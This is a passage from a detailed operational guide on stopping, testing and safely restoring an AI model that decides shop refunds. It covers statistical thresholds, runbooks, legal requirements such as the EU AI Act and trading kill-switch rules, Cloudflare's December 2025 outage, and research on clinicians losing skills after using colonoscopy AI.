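While the model is off, the shop gets no new evidence about it unless it runs the model in shadow mode, which means recording the model's decisions on live requests without using them. Shadow mode isn't suitable if a shutdown order covers all AI, or if the model's tools could still act on the outside world.

Engineers should look for the cause of a fault before they start counting, because a fault that appears only on Mondays would not show up in a Tuesday test. They should also restart the count whenever they or the provider changes the model.

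If staff check *n* decisions and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 checks with no errors. A model with a 1% error rate would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of making no mistakes in 300 decisions, and a worse model would have a smaller chance.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced. The drug may still cause that side effect in other people.

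For the refund model the test is too strict, because the model makes mistakes on 1% of decisions even when it is sound. It would fail 95% of the time, and the shop might never turn it back on. The shop only has to rule out an error rate that makes the model worse than the fallback, so it can allow a few mistakes:

| Test | Error rate it rules out, at 95% confidence | Chance that a sound model passes | Time at 50 checks an hour |
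|---|---|---|---|
| 50 checks, no errors | 6% or more | 61% | 1 hour |
| 300 checks, no errors | 1% or more | 5% | 6 hours |
| 300 checks, up to 6 errors | 4% or more | 97% | 6 hours |

The last test suits the shop best if the alternative to the model is the four basic rules, but six hours on those rules would make the queue too long and leave staff no time for checks. Adding the rule for small refunds gives staff back their 200 spare minutes an hour, enough for the 50 checks. Six hours on that fallback cost about $960 more than six hours on a sound model. Because this fallback costs only $360 an hour, the test can't rule out every error rate at which the model would cost more. A shop that wants more certainty can keep checking closely after it switches the model back on, when a moderately faulty model would cost it a few hundred dollars an hour.

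Either 300-check test gives little evidence about rare disasters. Even if staff find no leaked bank details in 300 decisions, the model could be leaking them in almost 1% of cases, or eight an hour. Staff would need 300,000 checks to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. After such a disaster, the shop has to find the cause, fix it, and add a separate control that blocks the harmful action whatever the model decides.

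The threshold for turning the model back on should be stricter than the one for turning it off. Suppose the shop applied a single threshold of 6% to each hour's 50 checks, and the model's true error rate was also 6%. By chance, about a third of the hourly samples would contain four or more mistakes, which is above the threshold, so the model would go on or off about 11 times a day. Each change can leave work unfinished, and two customers with the same claim could get different answers an hour apart.

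With separate thresholds, the shop turns the model off when the evidence for a fault reaches the stop level and keeps it off until it passes the 300-check test with at most six errors. A model with a true error rate of 6% would pass fewer than once in 1,000 attempts. A model that passes can return in stages under the runbook, with its CUSUM total reset to zero.

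## Writing the runbook

A runbook is the written procedure that on-call staff follow in an incident. Many runbooks for AI features begin with the dashboards that show whether something is wrong. *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed* recommends beginning with the controls instead, in a paragraph that gives the switch's exact name, its positions and who may use it. If the team can't write down the name, it probably hasn't built the switch.

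The refund service's runbook could begin like this:

```
Stop refund decisions:    switch set feature refund-decision off
Stop every model:         switch set everything off
See which servers obey:   switch status
Who may do this:          anyone on call, without asking
```

### The policy

The time limit in this table is the longest staff may take to act after they see the signal. Turning off refund decisions also bypasses the routing model, because the fixed rules handle every request first.

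| Condition | Scope of shutdown | Who may act | Time limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage: half of the last 100 calls fail | The failing model | Circuit breaker, then the on-call engineer | Breaker at once; engineer within 10 minutes if it keeps tripping | A tested second model, or the four basic rules. Approve small refunds automatically after 30 minutes |
| Suspected quality fault: the CUSUM total reaches 8, or staff find 3 errors in 50 checks | Refund decisions | On-call engineer or refunds manager | 5 minutes | The four basic rules, plus automatic approval of small refunds |
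| Data leak: one credible report that a customer saw another's details | Every path that uses the model, including its stored answers | On-call engineer, security staff or help-desk supervisor | At once | Fixed rules. No second model until staff know where the data came from |
| Unauthorised action: a model pays, sends or deletes something without permission | The model's tools, then the model | On-call engineer or security staff | At once | Staff carry out the actions themselves |
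| Legal or provider order | Whatever the order covers, or everything if that is unclear | On-call engineer; a lawyer then settles the scope | The order's deadline, or 15 minutes if it takes effect at once | Fixed rules. A second model only if the order allows one |
| Fault in a model that protects users | That model, once its fallback is running | On-call engineer for a stricter fallback, two people for a looser one | 15 minutes | Hold or refuse whatever nobody can check |

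An outsider could forge a legal order to disrupt the shop. But running refunds on the rules costs only $160 an hour more than running them on a sound model, so the engineer can obey an urgent order first and then call the regulator on a published number to check that it is genuine.

### Who may turn the model off

The on-call engineer should be able to turn off the model's refund decisions without approval. Suppose she suspects a fault at night, and reaching a manager takes half an hour. A model that gets 15% of its decisions wrong costs $3,000 an hour, while the rules cost $360 with small refunds approved automatically. Waiting for the manager would cost $1,320 more than switching to the rules immediately. If she acts alone and the model turns out to be sound, the shop loses $160 an hour until someone turns the model back on, perhaps an hour later.

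Let *p* be the chance that she is right about the fault. On average, asking first costs 1,320*p* dollars, even if the manager never makes a mistake, and acting alone costs 160 × (1 − *p*) dollars. Asking is cheaper only when *p* is below about 11%.

This assumes that the shop can quickly reverse a mistaken stop. If the model had to pass the six-hour test after every stop, a needless stop would cost $960, and asking first would be cheaper whenever *p* was below 42%. The runbook should therefore let two people lift a stop immediately if the reason for it proves false, for example if the "leaked" bank details belong to the customer who reported them. A statistical alarm is harder to disprove, so a stop based on one should last until the model passes the test.

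Some firms may prefer to let on-call staff switch to a smaller model on their own authority but require a director's approval to turn the feature off. This makes sense if the fallback is poor and directors can be reached quickly. An unclear policy is the worst option, because an engineer who doesn't know whether she may act will probably wait until someone more senior is available.

Requiring two people to agree on a stop can also delay it. If each has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the other, both will answer in that time only 81% of the time. At least one will answer 99% of the time, which is enough if either can act alone. Requiring a second person protects against a stolen login or a malicious employee, but the shop can get most of that protection by alerting the feature's owner and the security team whenever anyone uses the switch. At a hospital whose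 models help read scans, a needless stop could delay treatment, so requiring a second person may be worth the risk of a slower stop.

Turning the model back on is different because staff have time to check the evidence, and a mistake exposes customers to the fault again. The shop should require approval from the feature's owner and from someone who has checked the test results but didn't make the repair. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) similarly requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm, but its article on emergency cancellation has no approval step.

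*Article 14* of the EU AI Act also has a two-person rule for acting on a model's output. An organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces, can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement and border control are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

### Stops made in good faith

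The shop shouldn't punish an engineer for stopping the model in good faith under the policy, even if the model proves sound. At the CUSUM stop level of 8, almost half of the alarms are false by design, so blaming staff for those stops would punish them for following instructions.

It would also teach them to wait. With this fallback, the shop wants the model off once the chance of a fault passes about 6%, but an engineer who gets blamed for needless stops and not for slow ones might wait until she was 90% sure there was a fault.

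Protection from blame may make staff less careful about stopping the model. The shop should record the reason for every stop and review whether it was sensible given what the engineer knew at the time. If several needless stops have the same cause, the alarm probably needs adjusting. The protection wouldn't cover someone who turned the model off to win an argument, or who ignored a clear instruction to start the fallback first.

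### When the model protects users

Turning a model off should not always be easier than turning it on. A fraud model, content filter or medical alert protects people while it runs, so turning it off can expose them to harm immediately.

Suppose the shop takes 500 orders an hour, worth $100 each, and 1% are fraudulent. If an engineer turns off the fraud check and lets every order through, the shop loses an average of $500 an hour. If fraudsters notice and raise their share to 10%, it loses $5,000 an hour. Fraudsters therefore have a reason to trick the help desk into reporting a fault.

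For these models, the number of people needed to authorize a change should depend on how much harm it could expose people to. The on-call engineer could switch alone to a cautious setting that approves orders up to $50 and holds the rest, but letting every order through would require a second person. On a homework site, one person could withhold unfiltered text, but showing it would require two people.

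Even the cautious setting can do harm if it lasts too long, so the runbook should give the second person a deadline, such as 15 minutes, and name a deputy. If a language model is the only thing protecting people from physical danger, the design needs to change. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that such models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

### The first half-hour

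This procedure is for a suspected quality fault in the refund service. It assumes that the shop has 50 servers and that the stop alarm has just gone off.

| Minute | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | **Confirm.** Open the alarm and read three of the wrong decisions | They are real customers' refunds, and at least one is plainly wrong |
| 2–3 | **Switch.** Run the first command in the runbook and enter a reason | The switch shows a new version number |
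| 3–5 | **Verify.** Count model calls at the gateway, separately for each path | Refund calls fall from about 13 a minute to zero, and routing calls from about 17 to zero |
| 5–10 | **Check the fallback.** Watch the rules, then turn on automatic approval of small refunds | The rules settle about half of requests at first, then about four-fifths |
| 10–15 | **Tell people.** Start with staff, then customers and managers | Staff know which rules apply, and the refund page shows a notice |
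| 15–25 | **Preserve evidence.** Copy the records to storage that nobody on the team can edit | Someone else can open the copies |
| 25–30 | **Hand over.** Name a person to lead the investigation and set the time of the next update | The engineer can return to watching the service |

The engineer has two minutes to rule out an obvious false alarm, such as one set off by test data. She shouldn't look for the cause yet. If she still can't tell whether the fault is real, she should turn the model off.

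A minute without model calls doesn't prove that every server has applied the command. The 50 servers make a total of 800 refund calls an hour, so one that missed the command would make about 16, or one every four minutes. It has a 77% chance of making none in any one minute, and the engineer would have to watch for about 11 minutes to be 95% sure of catching it. The `switch status` command is quicker because it lists the version number each server is using. She should run it and also watch for calls, because a server could report the new version but still call the model through a path that doesn't check the switch. She should also check the provider's usage report, which includes calls that bypass the gateway.

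About 33 requests arrive in the first two minutes of the fallback check, and the rules should settle about half of them. If they settle only five, rule 3, which approves refunds for returned items, has probably stopped working, perhaps because the warehouse's records aren't loading. Staff would then receive 850 requests an hour instead of 500, and the queue would grow by 610 an hour instead of 260.

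For a quality fault, the engineer should turn on automatic approval of small refunds immediately, since the model will be off for at least the six hours the return test takes. A provider outage may end within minutes, so the engineer should wait half an hour before turning on automatic approval.

Staff should hear before customers do, because customers will ask them questions. The customer notice could read: "Refunds may take longer than usual. We have your request, and you don't need to send it again." The second sentence discourages duplicates. Staff may also need a one-page guide to settling cases without the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they recommend clear written procedures for interventions and incidents.

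The evidence should include the requests and answers since the last good check, the model's instructions, the name and version of the model, the alarm and the switch's log. The copies contain customers' personal data, so only the investigators should have access. If staff find a leak, they should block the stored answers immediately and copy them before deleting them. GitLab has its engineers record an emergency change of model as a production change request so others can trace it later. The shop's engineer could open such a record after an emergency stop.

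### If the switch does not work

If the gateway still shows model calls a minute after the command, the engineer should work through these steps, spending no more than two minutes on each:

1. Check the spelling and run the command again from a terminal.
2. Set the emergency copy of the switch, which is with another hosting company.
3. Stop sending customers to any server that still reports the old version.
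4. Block the route from the gateway to the provider at the firewall. If that fails, revoke the gateway's key.
5. Hold all refund payments in the payment system.

The on-call engineer shouldn't restart a server that missed the command to turn the AI off. If the server can't reach the settings store, it will load its last saved copy of the switch, which is still set to "on". She also shouldn't change the program during the emergency. Knight Capital's engineers did so in 2012 and spread the fault to seven healthy servers.

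The firewall comes fourth because it may cut off healthy models too. A model with a 15% error rate costs $44 a minute more than the rules, so she shouldn't spend half an hour trying to repair the first switch. In a data leak or an attack, she should start with step 4.

If the switch works but the rules fail, the shop can hold every request for staff, who can settle 240 an hour, so the queue grows by 760 an hour. After one hour of this, staff would need 19 more hours to clear the queue, and the waiting would cost about $3,800 in total. A faulty model costs $3,000 an hour. For about the first 47 minutes, holding requests is cheaper than leaving the model on, because the cost of waiting rises with the square of the time the shop holds them. After that, the refunds manager could turn the model back on with a low limit on each payment. This applies only to ordinary mistakes, and a model that has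 leaked bank details should stay off.

### Bringing the model back

Before turning the model back on, the team should understand what went wrong and fix it. *Manage*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations analyse the root cause of each deactivation, set criteria for redeployment, and retire components that can't be updated to meet those criteria.

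A shop that rents its model may never learn the cause of a fault. It can ask the provider for a written explanation and rerun the failed requests. If they now succeed but nobody knows why, the shop should test for longer, including at the times of day when the fault appeared.

The return can then proceed in stages:

| Stage | Model decisions used an hour | Length | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
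| Shadow mode | None | 6 hours, with 300 checks | 7 errors |
| 1% of traffic | 8 | 2 hours, checking every decision | 2 errors |
| 10% | 80 | 1 hour, with 50 checks | 3 errors |
| 50% | 400 | 1 hour, with 50 checks | 3 errors, or a growing staff queue |
| 100% | 800 | 1 hour, with 50 checks, then normal monitoring | 3 errors |

A single leak or unauthorised action at any stage ends the model's return to service. So do failed calls that trip the circuit breaker, unless a brief provider outage caused them. If a stage fails, staff turn the model off and start again from the investigation.

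A sound model has about a 95% chance of getting through the four live stages. The 1% stage provides little evidence about the error rate, because a model that gets 15% of its decisions wrong would pass it more than a quarter of the time. The stage is mainly for testing what shadow mode can't, such as whether each payment goes out only once and customers receive the right e-mail.

For ordinary mistakes, these live stages are hard to justify on cost. Keeping part of the traffic on the rules costs about $540 over the 1%, 10% and 50% stages. If the shop went straight to 100% and the model still had a 15% error rate, the CUSUM stop alarm would take about 35 minutes to go off, and the delay would cost about $1,500. The stages would save money only if there was more than a one-in-three chance that such a fault had got past shadow mode, but the 300-check test would almost never miss one.

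The stages are much more valuable after a leak. With a faulty model, the risk of a $2 million leak costs an average of $20,000 an hour at full traffic but only $200 at 1%. The shop should therefore use every stage after a leak, an unauthorised action or a fault with no known cause. After a quality fault with a known cause, it could go from shadow mode to 10% and then to 100%. After a plain outage, the circuit breaker can restore the model automatically if the provider hasn't changed it.

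To start the 1% stage, the engineer turns the model off for the other 99% of customers and then lifts the general stop. The software should keep each customer in the same group, so that someone who asks twice doesn't get two different answers. Under GitLab's instructions for restoring a model provider after an outage, engineers should remove only the settings they added, because older ones may still be needed. The removal can usually wait for the next ordinary deployment.

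If the shop approves small refunds automatically, the queue stays short. Without that rule, 1,040 requests are waiting after four hours, and up to 40% of them may be hard cases that the routing model will send to staff. Sending them all back through the software at once could give staff 416 extra cases. Staff have time for 40 extra cases an hour, so the shop should release 100 requests an hour, oldest first, which takes just over ten hours. The release should begin after the 100% stage, because staff need their spare time for checks until then.

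### Reviewing earlier decisions

The model will have made wrong decisions before anyone stopped it. The last time the CUSUM total was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the fault began. If the alarm took 35 minutes and the engineer another five, the model made about 530 decisions during the fault, about 80 of them wrong.

Checking all 530 requests would take staff 35 hours. Instead, the shop can run them through the repaired model, with payments turned off, and check only the decisions that differ. That might leave 90 cases, or six hours' work. Staff should also check a few of the decisions that match, in case both models made the same mistake. They should review refusals first, since customers who were wrongly refused are still owed money.

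The fallback's decisions need a review too. In six hours, rules 1 and 2 refuse about 900 requests, and staff could check 50 from each rule. If they find a wrong refusal, an engineer can look for other customers with the same problem.

### What the law and standards require

The specific rules below probably do not apply to the refund shop, although other laws, such as data protection laws, may. These rules matter more to a bank, a hospital or a trading firm.

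**The EU AI Act.** Articles 14 and 26 of the Act cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. A firm that builds its own system on a rented model may be both.

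Article 14 sets requirements for the system's design, so it mainly binds the provider. The people who oversee the system must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The provider can build these controls in or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't require a fallback. What counts as a safe state depends on the system.

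The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer who must wait for a director before stopping a harmful system might lack that authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The deployer can still organise its staff and resources as it chooses, including its on-call rota and approval rules.

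Neither article applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

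NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, though a customer's contract could make it binding. One of its outcomes is that an organisation has assigned responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The accompanying playbook suggests planning backup systems, setting thresholds for deactivation, checking which other systems a shutdown will affect, and preserving material for forensic and legal review. NIST says organisations can adopt as many or as few of these suggestions as they need, so each organisation sets its own thresholds, time limits and approval rules. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

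**Algorithmic trading.** Delegated Regulation 2017/589 applies to investment firms in the EU that trade by algorithm, whether or not they use AI. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The refund shop should record which path made each decision for the same reason.

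Cancelling existing orders doesn't stop an algorithm from sending new ones. Article 5 separately requires firms to use testing methods that ensure they can switch an algorithm off where necessary in stressed markets. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the Article 12 control or be able to contact someone who does. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for these duties.

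ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine several switches and procedures instead of using a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), trading venues must set policies on their members' kill functions and on suspending access, which gives the market a second safeguard outside the firm.

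Under Article 12, the firm largely decides who triggers the kill switch and when. The article doesn't require a substitute way to trade, since a firm can usually stop sending orders for a while. The refund shop has customers waiting for their money, so its runbook also needs to cover the fallback and the queue.

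## Testing the switch and keeping the fallback usable

Engineers who follow a runbook rely on its kill switch to work, but using the switch can itself cause an outage. This happened at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025, although its engineers had used their kill switch in several earlier incidents and were following a written procedure.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

That week, a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites, had become public, and Cloudflare was changing its firewall to protect customers. The firewall holds the body of each request in memory while it checks for attacks. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that engineers were gradually releasing a change that raised the limit on that memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. The tool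 had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off.

The engineers turned off their test rules with the kill switch, which sends its settings to every server within seconds. Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" makes the firewall run a second set of rules, and the test rules ran this way. Nobody had used the kill switch on an "execute" rule before.

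The firewall skipped the rule, as the engineers intended. But a later piece of code, simplified here, still expected its results:

```
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.execute.results = all_results[rule.execute.position]
```

A rule that has run carries a record named `execute`, which holds the position of its results. The skipped rule still had the action "execute" but no such record, so the program raised an error when it tried to read the record, and the visitor got an error page. Checking that the record existed before reading it would have prevented the failure.

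The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected customers who used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules with the older version of its proxy. They accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic. The newer version, written in a language with stricter checks, didn't have the bug, but it had crashed in November.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had its full effect by 08:48. Alarms went off at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The settings system took about a minute to spread the mistake and a minute to undo it. Engineers took the other 23 minutes to notice the problem, find the cause and decide what to do. A slower system would have exposed fewer customers before the alarm, but it would also have delayed the repair, and it would cause the same delay when stopping a faulty model.

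In the reliability formula, those 25 minutes count towards *s*, the failures that a switch causes while the main path is healthy. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can cause unforeseen failures.

Having several suppliers doesn't protect against a change that reaches all of them at once. Gergely's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* gives the example of Datadog, a monitoring company that ran on three cloud providers. In 2023 its machines installed the same operating system update around the same time, and the resulting outage cost it $5 million.

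### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare now releases most settings in stages through a system called Snapstone. Snapstone handles data files like the one behind the November outage and control flags like the one behind the December outage. If a server can't read a new setting, it keeps the last good one where possible. Otherwise, the product fails open or closed, depending on whether its team judged reduced service to be better than none. Bot scoring fails open, so websites stay up without the scores.

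Only a handful of people used to have emergency access to Cloudflare's internal tools, and that access covered few of the tools. The company used backup routes to extend it to 18 key services and, after some smaller exercises, held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. Automated checks keep the backup routes working, and drills give people practice using them under pressure. A new communications team also practised sending customers updates at fixed intervals, even when there is no news.

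Cloudflare wrote a set of mandatory engineering rules, and AI tools review all its code against them. If the company turned off every model, it would lose that review. An operator that adopts this kind of AI review needs people who can review emergency changes by hand.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since the repairs address both bugs directly, but it is the company's own assessment. Cloudflare reported how many people attended the April drill, but not how long staff took or how many got in.

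### Keeping an emergency switch fast

Gradual release slows a kill switch when speed matters most. Cloudflare says that changes no longer arrive instantly "in most cases", but it doesn't describe a faster route for emergencies.

An operator can test the "off" setting gradually before an emergency. After each new release, the refund shop could run a planned test on a quiet morning, sending "off" to one server, then five, then all 50. In an emergency, it could then send "off" to every server at once, because each would already have run that version of the code with that setting.

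The shop could also try the setting on one server during the emergency. But at 1,000 requests an hour across 50 servers, each server gets only one every three minutes, so staff would have to send that server a batch of stored test requests. If this delays the full switch by a minute, and the faulty model costs $1,800 an hour more than the rules, the delay costs $30. If the switch is broken and takes the service down for 25 minutes, as Cloudflare's did, about 417 customers have to ask again. If each loses an hour, valued at $0.50, the outage costs about $208. The test is therefore worth the delay only if the chance that the switch is broken is more than about one in seven.

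A company that tests its switch regularly should therefore send "off" everywhere at once. Gergely similarly argues that rolling out settings in stages slows down every change and doesn't make much sense for smaller companies. Cloudflare has far more to lose, because a bad setting there can take down other companies' websites.

Automatically reversing a kill switch also needs care because it turns the faulty model back on. If errors jump after someone switches the model off, the software should hold requests for staff until an engineer decides what to do.

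### A test plan

Cloudflare's switch skipped the rule correctly but the failure came afterwards, so a test that checked only the skip would have passed. Each test should follow a request to the end, including the payment, the e-mail to the customer and any report that uses the result.

The refund service's switch has five levels, each on or off, which makes 32 states. A missing setting and an unrecognised value bring the total to 34. Testing each state with each of the three paths in the inventory takes 102 tests. At five seconds each, they finish in under nine minutes, so the shop can run them before every release. If the shop adds an agent, it needs tests for the agent's path too.

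A company with ten independent feature switches can't test all 1,024 combinations, but it can test 57 of them: everything on, everything off, each feature off alone, and each pair off together. These tests find faults that involve one or two switches. Testing a single switch on each type of rule would have exposed Cloudflare's bug.

| Test | What to do | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every value with every path | Run the 102 combinations to the last step | The right path answers, nothing fails later, and the gateway sees no calls from a path that is off |
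| Unreachable settings store | Block the store, then set the emergency copy to "off" | Servers keep their last setting and raise an alarm, then all obey the emergency copy within a minute |
| Full load on the fallback | Replay 2,000 requests an hour, twice the usual number, for four hours | 99% get a decision or a place in the staff queue within two seconds |
| Restart while off | Block the store, restart every server and add one with no saved setting | No server calls the model |
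| Return to service | Turn the model on for 1% of customers while old answers are still arriving | Only those customers reach the model, the software discards the old answers, and nobody gets two payments |
| On-call drill | Without warning, ask the person on call to stop refund decisions | All 50 servers obey within five minutes, and the person needs only the runbook |

The load test needs a full-size copy of the order database, because a small copy may respond much faster than the real one. The test can't cover the staff, so the shop has to work out their queue separately.

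In each test, the shop should record how long the last server takes to carry out the command, since an average would hide a server that never received it. The shop should also record the number of model calls made after the command, the share of requests answered, and the share answered correctly.

Occasional drills give little evidence about coverage, the chance that the fallback works when needed. A switch that works only 47% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing four drills in a row. To be 95% confident that the switch works at least 90% of the time, the shop needs 29 successes in a row, which would take about seven years of quarterly drills or seven months of weekly ones. Each weekly drill, which turns off refund decisions for ten minutes while small refunds are approved automatically, costs about $27.

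Drills on quiet days tend to overstate coverage, so some should include a second problem, such as a slow order database or a failed login system.

### Sending live traffic through the fallback

Gabrielson advises running a fallback in production as often as possible. Following that advice, the shop can go further than weekly drills by always routing a small share of requests, say 2%, through the fixed rules.

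During a shutdown, the four basic rules cost about $1,000 an hour more than a sound model, so using them for a 2% share would cost about $20 an hour. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the extra cost comes from customers waiting in a queue, and a 2% share doesn't create a queue. If small refunds are approved automatically, the difference falls to $160 an hour and the 2% share costs $3.20 an hour, or about $28,000 a year. A shop that finds this too expensive can use a smaller share and wait longer for the same evidence.

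The rules receive 20 requests an hour, of which they refuse 3, approve 13 and send 4 to staff. Each hour, an employee can read all 3 refusals before they go out and check 2 of the approvals, which takes 20 minutes at four minutes each. At that rate, the shop checks 336 approvals in a week. If the true error rate for approvals is 4.6%, as the earlier figures imply, the rate measured over that week will usually be within about 2.2 percentage points of it.

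Live use also reveals when a rule has broken or gone out of date. Rule 3, which relies on the warehouse's records, normally approves about seven of these requests an hour. While it is working properly, an hour with no approvals should happen by chance only about once in 1,000 hours, so the shop could set an alarm for it. If someone extended the refund period but forgot to update rule 2, the employee who reads the refusals would probably notice the same day.

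The shop should use the customer level of the kill switch to move the 2% to the rules, so that live traffic tests the switch as well as the rules. It should pick the customers at random and change the group every month, so that the same people don't always get the weaker service and fraudsters can't find out who is on the rules.

Twenty requests an hour are too few to test the rules under full load, so the shop still needs the load test. The stored fraud scores need a separate live test, because a request that bypasses the refund model can still depend on a score.

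### When live use is unethical or unlawful

An operator can reasonably give some customers worse service to keep a fallback working if the harm is small and the operator can put it right, as with a refund that arrives an hour late, but not if the harm could be a missed cancer.

Hospitals have reason to worry about turning off AI for practice when it helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for military veterans. Detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted the AI and fell slightly at sites that didn't. If the AI caused the whole increase, doctors who turned it off for 1,000 patients would find growths in about 40 fewer people. A hospital that believed this should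 have its doctors practise on simulators or recorded examinations instead.

Using the fallback on live cases may also be unlawful if it leaves out a check the law requires. A bank can't skip mandatory screening for 2% of its payments to test the fallback. A customer with a legal right to a refund has that right whether the AI or the fallback handles the request, which is another reason for an employee to read each refusal. Choosing the 2% by age or neighbourhood could be illegal discrimination. In medicine, comparing two kinds of care may need an ethics committee's approval.

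If letting the rules decide live requests is unacceptable, the shop can run them on every request and record their decisions, but act only on the model's decisions. This harms no customer and produces 50 times as much data as using the rules for 2% of requests, but it doesn't test the payments or the e-mails.

### Whether people keep the skill

Many fallbacks rely on people who used to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence on whether they still can is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. An ethics committee approved the trial without requiring patients' consent, partly because the device was already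 in routine use.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

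The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also below the original rate, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

The trial randomised the days with and without AI, but not the periods before and after its introduction, so something else may have changed between the periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have worked faster. The study had no data on how long the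 doctors spent looking, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. Zhou also notes that the overall detection rate was low compared with the US target of 35%. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Later studies have not confirmed the decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not fall, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. Okumura's team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026) that studies of the question differ too much for definitive conclusions.

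*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is removed. In this Norwegian trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for experienced doctors included a drop of roughly five percentage points. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

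Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But if a model failed without warning, staff would still be at their weakest in the first hours of the shutdown.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. Clinicians are more worried than this evidence warrants. In a US survey reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

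### Practice requirements

Operators can measure their own staff's performance before the scientific question is settled. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling practice with the AI off and tracking performance with and without AI separately. They argue that practising less of what a tool does well isn't harmful in itself, provided the institution preserves the skills it needs when the tool fails. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their Polish study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

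Practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors did about 47% of their examinations without AI in the later period, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, even working without it nearly half the time did not prevent it. The refund shop should therefore set its requirements in terms of results as well as hours:

- **Accuracy.** Each employee regularly decides ordinary requests without seeing the model's answer. The shop sets a maximum error rate and retrains anyone who exceeds it.
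- **Speed.** The shop's plans assume 12 requests an hour from each of its 20 staff. If they slowed to 10, they could handle only 200 an hour, and a shutdown on the basic rules would add 300 requests an hour to the queue instead of 260.
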